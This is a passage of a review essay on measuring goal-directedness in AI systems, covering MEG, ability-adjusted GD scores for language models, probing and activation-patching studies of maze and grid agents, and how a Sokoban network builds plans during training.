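The test used a small grid-world with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for an unknown rate of mistakes. The device descriptions predicted each move from what was in the cell ahead and which way the system had last moved. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

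| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
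| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions. The other classifications depend more on what the researchers included in their lists. The system that turned at walls could not count as an agent with the goal of avoiding walls, because every goal on the list was to reach a balloon. The classification of the path toward two balloons reversed once agents were allowed to switch goals.

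The random walk is a bigger problem for dating the onset of goal-directedness. Guessing uniformly among four directions would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, so both descriptions did worse than guessing. The formula still returned a 92 percent probability of a device, because it only compares the two descriptions with each other. An untrained network could get the same result even if neither description fits it well.

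A longer list of devices creates a different problem. If it includes every possible computer program, some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so a device description can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra code. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for their running time, but then almost everything may look like an agent unless agents are penalized too.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them toward a given goal, instead of comparing competing predictions. This test is strict, and a half-trained network would presumably fail it as soon as it made a mistake.

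### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random guessing instead. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Testers then have to work out what behaviour this goal predicts. Assuming perfect play would be too strict, since a clumsy system can have a goal as well. So for every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. For a single decision, these noisy-optimal policies have the form

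π_β(d | s) = exp(β·u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′, s))

Here s is what the system observes, u(d, s) is the expected utility of option d, and the sum is over all options. The number β sets how reliably the policy picks better options. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random, at very high values it almost always chooses the best option, and at negative values it favours the worst.

MEG is the margin by which the best-fitting of these policies out-predicts a uniform guess:

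MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions, k is the number of options at each one, and E is the average over the situations the system encounters and the choices it makes in them.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and moves left or right. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)) that the mouse approaches the cheese. If the mouse always does so, the predicted probability tends to 1 as β grows, and its logarithm tends to 0. The logarithm for a uniform guess is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or ln 2.

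If the mouse approaches 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting policy does so too, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. Both results agree with those that MacDermott and colleagues report. (They label the second policy with an expected utility of 0.8, which should be 0.6 with these payoffs, but this doesn't affect the score.)

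A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but its MEG toward the cheese is 0 because it finds the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69, so testers have to vary the cheese's location. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that finds it 80 percent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that testers can multiply the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance. This would be sensible for checkpoints, since otherwise a network that learned to avoid the marked square would appear to be pursuing it.

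### How MEG behaves near zero

MEG rises much more slowly than Lee and McShea's persistence when biases are small. If we treat every move as a two-way choice between nearer and further, the three invented grid-world checkpoints with persistence scores of 0.02, 0.40 and 0.90 have MEG scores per move of 0.0002, 0.08 and 0.49. When the two options are equally common and both scores are small, MEG is roughly half the square of persistence. The same network would therefore seem to acquire its goal later and more suddenly on a graph of MEG than on a graph of persistence.

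Testers who have only a record of a system's moves can estimate the score by averaging over those moves. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased. That is true for a fixed β, but fitting β to the same moves pushes the score upward. For N independent two-way choices made entirely at random, the expected estimate is about 1/(2N) per choice instead of 0. With 100 choices that is 0.005, far more than the true value at the first checkpoint above. Fitting β on half of the moves and scoring the other half would avoid this bias.

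### Longer tasks and unknown goals

In a longer task, the value of an action depends on later actions. The algorithm therefore works backward from the last step, giving each action a value that takes into account that later choices may be imperfect. It then compares the system's average utility with the model policy's, raising β if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse, until the two match. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions (ten two-way choices can give up to 6.9), so only scores from tests of the same length are comparable.

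When testers don't know the goal, they can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to assign a utility to each state and adjusted its weights along with β. The class of utility functions must be limited. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. They therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little.

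They tested both versions in a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top. The agent starts in the top left corner and gains 10 in a goal square at the top right, but loses 10 on the cliff and 1 anywhere else. Wind sometimes blows it one square further up than its move would take it.

The first experiment made a good policy worse by having it act at random some of the time. MEG toward the true reward was 2.4 at a randomness setting of 0.1, 0.2 at 0.5, and close to zero above that. When the algorithm had to search for a goal, the score was 26.1 at 0.1 and 2.9 at 0.5.

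In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal region grew from one square to four. MEG toward the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the overall fall as a sign that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The search version stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better than the true reward did. With one goal square, the search version scored only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, so the search missed a goal that predicted the behavior better.

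If both experiments used the one-square goal, adding a little randomness cut the known-goal score from 37.8 to 2.4. This seems far too large a drop for an agent that still mostly plays well. The score probably fell so far because noisy-optimal policies make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, whereas this agent was as likely to blunder beside the cliff as anywhere else. Partly trained networks may well make serious mistakes too, and MEG could then badly understate how strongly they pursue the goal.

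### Separating willingness from ability

Testers can't tell from a low MEG score whether a system lacks the goal or the skill to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about comparing agents with an optimal policy. In its experiments, a language model agent took standard ability tests, then faced changes to its surroundings that didn't make the task harder. The agent coped with those changes, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected it.

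Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built ability into the score. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result)

This resembles the persistence formula, except that the denominator depends on what the system itself can do. Suppose, with invented values, that a model builds a 17 cm tower, random choices would give 15 cm, and the model's skills would allow 18 cm. Its GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3, even if a more able model could have built a 19 cm tower.

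The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with a typical error of 10 percent. It could measure as often as it liked, and averaging four readings would halve the error. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well the model could measure by asking it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 towers. For each, they added errors from those estimates to the blocks' true heights and chose the two blocks that then looked tallest. They took the average height of these towers as the best result the model's measuring ability allowed.

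Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia. A fourth task added measuring to all of this.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Neither did the third task perfectly, but both had very high goal-directedness on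 it because they built as well within the larger task as when building was the whole task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues recorded whether models rebuilt a tower after it fell, which is close to the biologists' idea of persistence. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

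The measure's main weakness is that ability tests also require effort. A model that is careless even when it has only one block to measure will appear less able than it is, and its GD will be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. In support, they show that the Gemini models generally did better when led through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation, so the length of the text can't fully explain the shortfall on the full task. Poor planning might still explain it, since leading a model through the steps also spares it from organising them. Judging by the logs, however, the models nearly always had the right approach.

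GD could also fall during training without the network pursuing the goal any less. Suppose a network is able to beat random choice by at most 1 cm at one checkpoint and 3 cm at the next, while its actual margin rises from 0.9 to 1.5 cm. GD drops from 0.9 to 0.5, although the towers have improved. Testers should plot the numerator and denominator separately.

### An absent cheese, a black hole and two mice

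Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG on awkward variations of the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese. They argue that every strategy then does equally well, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, and the mouse counts as directed toward something it can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG gives a system a score of zero for any utility it cannot influence. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random one is uniform guessing, which is also the baseline MEG compares against. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest possible score, so every behaviour in a maze without cheese is equally goal-directed toward cheese. They are right, but this is harmless if we treat MEG as a measure of evidence. Behaviour in that maze provides no evidence about whether the system pursues cheese, so testing for that goal requires a maze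 with cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choice now leads causally to its fate, so they suspect that the proof may no longer apply and that the answer depends on how we draw the diagram. But by definition, MEG is zero if both moves lead to the same outcome with the same utility, because uniform guessing is again the only noisy-optimal policy. MEG can rise above zero only if utility also depends on something else, such as the route, and that would be a different goal.

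Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that measuring ability first might deal with such cases. This would identify them but not produce a score, because when nothing the mouse can do affects the result, its best and random results are equal, and GD is zero divided by zero.

Whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or just any cheese is harder to settle with MEG, because two goals get the same score if they predict the same choices in the situations tested. As with devaluation, testers can distinguish particular pairs of goals but can never rule out every alternative. They may not need to do so to tell when goal-directedness first appears, as long as they report which goals they distinguished and describe the result as a bias toward "cheese or anything that went with it in our tests".

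In the last case, two mice watch each other while both decide where to go. Each choice depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the methods behind MEG require a diagram without loops. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the calculations grow quickly, especially if each mouse considers what the other expects it to do and might move away from the cheese as a bluff.

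When testing a network, testers can avoid this problem by letting each mouse see the other's previous move instead of its present one, which removes the loop. They can also freeze one mouse's policy and treat it as part of the other's surroundings. If bluffing works against that opponent, the noisy-optimal policies will include bluffs, and a bluffing mouse will get credit for them. The score then holds only for that opponent, so testers should use the same one for every checkpoint. Neither method helps when two networks are learning from each other. In that case, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that simple causal models leave out much of what matters.

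### The observer's frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from conditions much like Barandiaran's and argue more generally that an observer has to make a choice before testing any of them, such as where the system's boundary lies or which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call the set of choices a *reference frame*. The observer also needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without one, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

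One of their arguments is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. MEG handles this case because the noisy-optimal policy for a system indifferent to all outcomes is uniform guessing, so that goal explains nothing and scores zero. The broken thermostat is a harder case, because it gets the highest score if utility can depend on its output, and only the tester's choice of variables prevents this.

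Whether a system counts as an agent can even depend on how an observer draws its causal diagram. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) devised an algorithm that detects agents in causal diagrams by checking whether a system adapts when its environment works differently. MacDermott and colleagues show that the algorithm finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but none in another, although both diagrams represent essentially the same causal structure.

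Where testers draw the system's boundary also affects a neural network's score. A network usually outputs a probability for each action, and a separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities. A network that gives going to the cheese a probability of 0.51 has a MEG of 0.0002. If testers replace the random step with one that always takes the most likely action, the network always goes to the cheese and scores 0.69. The weights are the same, but goal-directedness could appear to begin at a much earlier checkpoint.

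Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They leave a formal proof to future work. Their philosophical argument establishes that testers must choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who both measure a car's speed relative to the road will agree. Similarly, testers can agree on how the score changes across a series of checkpoints if they all use the same boundary, variables and method of choosing actions throughout. They will still need a reason to prefer their frame if another one dates the change differently, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible.

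### What a series of checkpoints would need

| Measure | What testers must provide | Likely result for an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Recorded moves, lists of goals and device rules, and a model of the surroundings | "Device", even if neither description predicts it well |
| MEG | The ability to run other policies in the same surroundings, and a goal or class of goals | Near 0 toward a known goal, if the tests vary where the goal is |
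| GD | Tasks that divide into subtasks, and a network able to attempt them | Undefined, because it has no ability to use |

The version of MEG that searches over possible goals can give a high score to an untrained network. Random weights don't always produce random behaviour, and an untrained network may happen to go left every time. The goal of being on the left would then predict the network's behaviour very well. Testers should therefore measure the null baseline on many untrained networks instead of assuming that it is zero.

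MEG also depends on which situations a network encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. Starting every checkpoint from the same wide range of positions would reduce this problem.

Nobody seems to have published any of these three measures for a series of training checkpoints. Everitt and colleagues suggest using GD to monitor training, but they tested only finished models. MacDermott's team made policies progressively more random, which resembles a training run in reverse, though a real network's mistakes would follow a different pattern. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) came closer. It used trained classifiers to produce a different kind of score for simulated taxi drivers, and the scores stayed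 near zero however long the drivers had trained.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tracked two related quantities while training agents to search a 96 × 96 world for food and water and avoid predators. As training went on, the randomness of the agents' choices fell and their cross-entropy against a "greedy choice" baseline rose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a shift from undirected exploration to confident, goal-directed behaviour.

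Falling randomness alone can't establish that, since an agent that settles into walking in circles also becomes less random. The rise in cross-entropy is hard to interpret, because cross-entropy normally measures disagreement, so a rise would suggest that the agents were moving away from the greedy choices. MEG could address the question more directly, using the reward for staying healthy, fed, watered and rested as the utility function. But this would first require computing noisy-optimal policies for a large world that the agents see only in part, and MacDermott's team has so far computed such policies only for a grid of 40 squares.

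## Evidence of goals and plans inside trained networks

An agent that moves away from a marked square may still have the goal of reaching it but be wrong about where the square is. Another agent may reach the square only through a shortcut that works while the square stays in one place. Moving the square reveals the shortcut, but an agent's moves rarely show whether it lacks the goal or has an inaccurate internal map. Some researchers therefore look for both the goal and the map inside the network.

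### Present in the network or used by it

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact, such as where the goal is, from a network's activations (the numbers its units pass along). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. More flexible probes are themselves small neural networks. If a probe predicts correctly on new inputs, the activations contain information about that fact.

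Even if a probe can easily read a property from a network's earlier layers, the later layers may not use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. A flexible probe might also locate the cheese in a maze from the activations of an untrained network, because the input image shows where the cheese is and random weights can scramble the image without erasing that information. Studies of when a goal representation emerges during training should therefore compare the probe's accuracy with that of the same probe on untrained networks, rather than with random guessing.

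The probe may also learn part of the task itself, rather than only reading out what the network represents. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which is to train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. If the probe scored, hypothetically, 90 percent on the real task and 85 percent on the control task, much of its success might come from memorising labels.

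Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information in its activations. In *activation patching*, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output shifts toward that of the run they copied from. They can also delete the information that a probe found. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property doesn't correlate with the property's importance to the network's task.

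*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image networks that count objects, probes could read the count from some final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. Patching certain middle-layer activations did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

### A language model's map of a grid

The most thorough attempt to combine behavioural tests with probes is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, text drawings of grids 7 to 15 squares wide. Each drawing showed the whole grid, and the model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

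Researchers rotated the grids, reflected them, exchanged rows with columns, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's success or accuracy across 300 pairs of grids. The model is therefore unlikely to rely on a crude shortcut, such as a preference for moving right.

A useless key did change the model's behavior. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, it picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress from training text about games, which would make the key a proxy cue. But the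 instructions they gave the model also explain at length how keys open doors, and that might be enough to produce the effect.

To look for a map of the grid, they trained probes to predict each square's contents from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. A flexible probe was right about 70 percent of the time overall and 75.7 percent of the time on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe on those grids. The map was coarse, and the probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two squares off. The probe also received the coordinates of the square it was classifying, so it could have learned regularities of the grids, such as walls along the edges, without using the activations. Training a probe on the coordinates alone would show how much this contributed.

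Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's wrong moves against the decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of those moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure also needs a null baseline. On a grid without walls, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so a map with the goal in a random place would make about half of the wrong moves look right. The share would be lower in a maze with a single route. Among the grids where the model made mistakes, the actual figure for those with the fewest walls was 88.4 percent, well above what a random map would give. In the densest mazes, where the model made mistakes most often, it was 37.4 percent, and a scrambled map might do nearly as well.

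If the probe had recovered the model's internal picture of the grid, the model's moves should also fit that picture better than they fit the real grid. They fitted it slightly worse, with 82.5 percent of moves matching the picture and about 87 percent matching the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their use of a single best guess for each position, and the fit improved when they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions. But extra candidates give every move more chances to count as right, so a fair comparison would allow the same number of candidates around the true positions.

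Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves. The best one predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. Over the same span, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 percent. The model's activations seem to shift from encoding the layout of the grid toward encoding the next step. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1 percent, but paths often run straight, so always guessing five moves in one direction would also do better than random guessing.

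The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a second copy of each grid and patched activations between the two runs. They tested three layers one at a time, and patching never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching the grid text is much like showing the model the other grid, and patching just before the answer is much like copying the answer from the other run, so neither reveals how the model gets from the grid to its move.

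Single-layer patching may have failed because the information in the map is spread over many layers, so the failure doesn't show that the model doesn't use the map. Still, researchers have shown only that they can read the map, not that the model uses it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result. A probe predicted fairly well how settled an agent's next action was, but pushing the activations toward a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. The researchers knew of no direction that reliably steers this model, so they had no positive control to show that their method could work.

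All of Arghal's results come from one small model on a low reasoning setting, so they are a poor guide to how larger current models represent goals.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Better causal evidence comes from an older and much simpler network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82 percent accuracy.

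The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze's layout. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 that marked the cheese's position. They then replaced the activations in those 11 with activations from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly, though not only, through the cheese's position. Eleven randomly chosen channels showed no such difference in a related test.

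The researchers could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting a single matching activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a high value. They measured success by the typical probability of taking the correct step along the direct path, which averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step path without error only 1.3 percent of the time, and at 0.695 only 2.6 percent. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

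Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but "representations of the cheese's location" may be more accurate. In another experiment, they subtracted the change that cheese causes in the network's activations, and the agent largely ignored the cheese. They note that this usually had the same effect as hiding it. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, the edits look more like changes to a belief than to a desire. They still show that a signal from the cheese steers the agent, just as the experiment with indestructible cAMP showed that a chemical signal steers amoebae.

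That signal doesn't always determine which way the network moves. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that channels nearer the output, which indicate the direction to move, point to the cheese when it is in the training region but often point to the top right when it is elsewhere. A probe that found the cheese's position halfway through the network would not detect this difference.

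### The same goal in different weights

Other networks may not have channels dedicated to a single goal, like the cheese channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order. Its network used the same channels for all three keys, but at different strengths. Adding the same constant to every activation in a layer switched the agent from taking the blue key first in 93 percent of runs to taking the green key first in 94 percent, and the agent could still navigate.

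Such a large shift may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. In a second intervention, setting activations to zero for some arms of a maze made the agent go to the remaining arm every time. This result is more convincing because zero is within the normal range of activations.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this kind of variety prevents researchers from finding goals in a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Neither kind of probe did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because too many different sets of weights can realise the same goal, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*.

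This could happen in a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weight pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, but a linear probe that adds the weights scores the first pair 5 and the second −5. Training from random weights is equally likely to end at either pair. Whatever multipliers the probe applies to the weights, its scores for networks trained on the same task will tend to fall equally on both sides of zero.

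Multiplying the two weights would identify the function immediately, as would running the networks on the same few points and comparing their answers. A flexible probe could in principle learn to calculate such products, but 1,000 examples may be too few when each network has many weights. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that their probes may explain the failure, though they find this less likely because both kinds failed. Giving the probes the products as well would have been a useful positive control.

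The experiment is a good reason not to expect one probe to recognise a goal from the raw weights of any network. It is much weaker evidence against finding a goal in a particular network while it runs, as Mini and colleagues did. The small networks also only sorted points, so they had no outcome to reach and nothing to correct after a disturbance.

Rajcic and Søgaard separately argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse can reliably find cheese by searching for something yellow, even if nothing inside it corresponds to cheese. Yellow is then another proxy cue, which experimenters can separate from the cheese.

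### Detecting a goal or detecting the training

Xu and Rivera wanted a classifier that would recognise goal-directedness in general, whatever the goal. They start by comparing two ways of producing a policy, which are to choose its actions at random, or to invent a reward at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | invented reward) / P(π | random actions)

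Nobody can list every possible reward, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of both kinds of policy and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, then G = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a G of 4. Another version compares *sparse* rewards, which only a few states provide, with *dense* ones, which nearly every state provides. The reasoning is that a policy suited to sparse rewards has to look further ahead.

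For language models, they used the share of each text that was scored as a stand-in for reward density. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B further on maths problems and scored each copy on one random fragment of every text (the sparse case), on ten fragments, or on all of them (the dense case). A classifier trained on activations from the one-fragment and all-fragment copies also worked on copies trained on a second set of problems. It placed the ten-fragment copies in between, though it was not trained on any of them. It also labelled models trained with direct preference optimisation, which gives one signal per text, as sparse with about 66 percent accuracy.

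The classifier may only be detecting the training set-up. All of the copies learned to predict the text of maths solutions, and nothing suggests that the one-fragment copies pursued an outcome more than the others did. But the one-fragment copies got much less information from each text, so the classifier may be responding to how much training changed each copy. Researchers could check this by training an all-fragment copy on less material, so that it changes only as much as a one-fragment copy, and seeing how the classifier labels it.

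Xu and Rivera acknowledge that a classifier shouldn't assume that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed policies, because that is the hypothesis they want to test. They also report that their method failed a test in which they altered 70 to 80 actions in the policies of simulated taxi drivers so that the drivers got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. This is strong evidence against using these classifiers to test for goal-directedness, because a driver stuck in a loop has lost the persistence that most biologists would require.

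### Tracing a pathway and breaking it

Biologists need more than a correlation between a molecule and a cell's movements to explain how the cell finds food. In *E. coli*, they traced the signal from receptor to motor, then disabled adaptation, one part of this pathway, without stopping the cell from sensing the attractant. Researchers can apply the same standard to a network. Blocking the suspected goal signal should stop the agent from heading for the marked square but leave it able to avoid walls and move competently. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen activations should have much less effect.

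*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) comes close to this test for language models. It separates the internal features that a probe relied on from those that the model's output was sensitive to. Removing features that appeared in both groups flipped the output far more often than removing random features or those that only the probe used, and the text stayed coherent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further, tracing how a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban builds a plan.

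A failed intervention is weak evidence that a goal is absent, because a network that keeps going to the square after such damage may have a second pathway, as the maze-solver evidently does. A successful intervention doesn't rule out other explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends treating such pathways only as ways to change behaviour until researchers have ruled out the alternatives.

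To apply this to checkpoints, testers would have to find the pathway again in each one. In the Cape Town network, the general mechanism persisted across checkpoints but the roles of individual channels drifted, so a probe or an edit that works on one checkpoint may fail on the next even if the goal hasn't changed. Testers could use one set of mazes to find the channels that mark the square in each checkpoint, then patch those channels in another set. They could then track how much more often the agent's move changes when the patch comes from a maze with the square elsewhere than when it comes from one with the square in the same place. For the maze-solver, that difference was 29 percentage points (40% versus 11%).

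## Tracking goal pursuit across training checkpoints

Researchers have estimated roughly when during training one network developed both its internal mechanisms and the behaviour they produce. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) explained that he was training it because he wanted a way to find out whether any particular model is goal-directed, and because DeepMind researchers had already shown that a network of this design solved more levels when made to wait before its first move.

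### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 points for every step. The network has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves, and it isn't explicitly trained to plan.

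Before each move, the network runs the board through its three layers three times. Each layer has 32 channels, which roughly line up with the board, as the maze-solving network's channels did with its maze. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*, which hold planned moves. Strong activity at one square of a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. A chain of active squares from a box to a target therefore represents a plan. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3 percent, and doing it to the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5 percent.

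The plan starts when weights that respond to boxes and targets activate a few squares next to them. *Plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that carry activity from one square to the next, then lengthen these pieces forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Other kernels make a path turn by carrying activity into the channel for a different direction, but they are weaker, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it. At a wall the activity becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative values back along the path and erase it. Channels for different directions also suppress one another at each square until only the most active direction remains, a mechanism called *winner-takes-all*.

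To check the erasing step, the researchers made the negative values near a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They also found that the network usually takes short routes because it takes whichever path connects first, which is normally the shortest since activity spreads one square at a time. They loaded its memory with two unfinished paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The slime mould *Physarum* also finds short routes without anything comparing their lengths.

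The researchers call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The network seems to have the kind of inner representation that Okasha wanted to retain from Mayr's theory.

### When the parts appear

The paper dates only the winner-takes-all mechanism. At each checkpoint, the researchers averaged the weights that connect each direction's channels to themselves (*self*) and to the channels for other directions (*cross*), and calculated

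W = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

For the first 10 million training steps, both averages were close to zero and W was about −1. Over the next 9 million steps, *self* became positive and *cross* became negative. W reached +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the way through the 2-billion-step training run.

This date shows only when the connections had the right signs, because W equals +1 whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, however small they are. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same score as 0.5 and −0.2, the approximate final weights. At 19 million steps, the connections may still have been too weak for one path to suppress its rival. When the researchers cut the connections between two directions in the finished network, two rival paths stayed active together. Repeating this test at each checkpoint would show when the mechanism starts to work.

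The paper reports that the plan extension kernels and the winner-takes-all mechanism emerge in distinct phases, but gives no step counts for the kernels or the path channels. Four other networks, trained from different random weights, ended up with similar parts, but the timing of these phases comes from only one network.

### When waiting starts to help

Earlier, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that six idle steps at the start of a level raised the same network's success on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6 to 81.3 percent, apparently because the network had time to develop its plan before making an irreversible push. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

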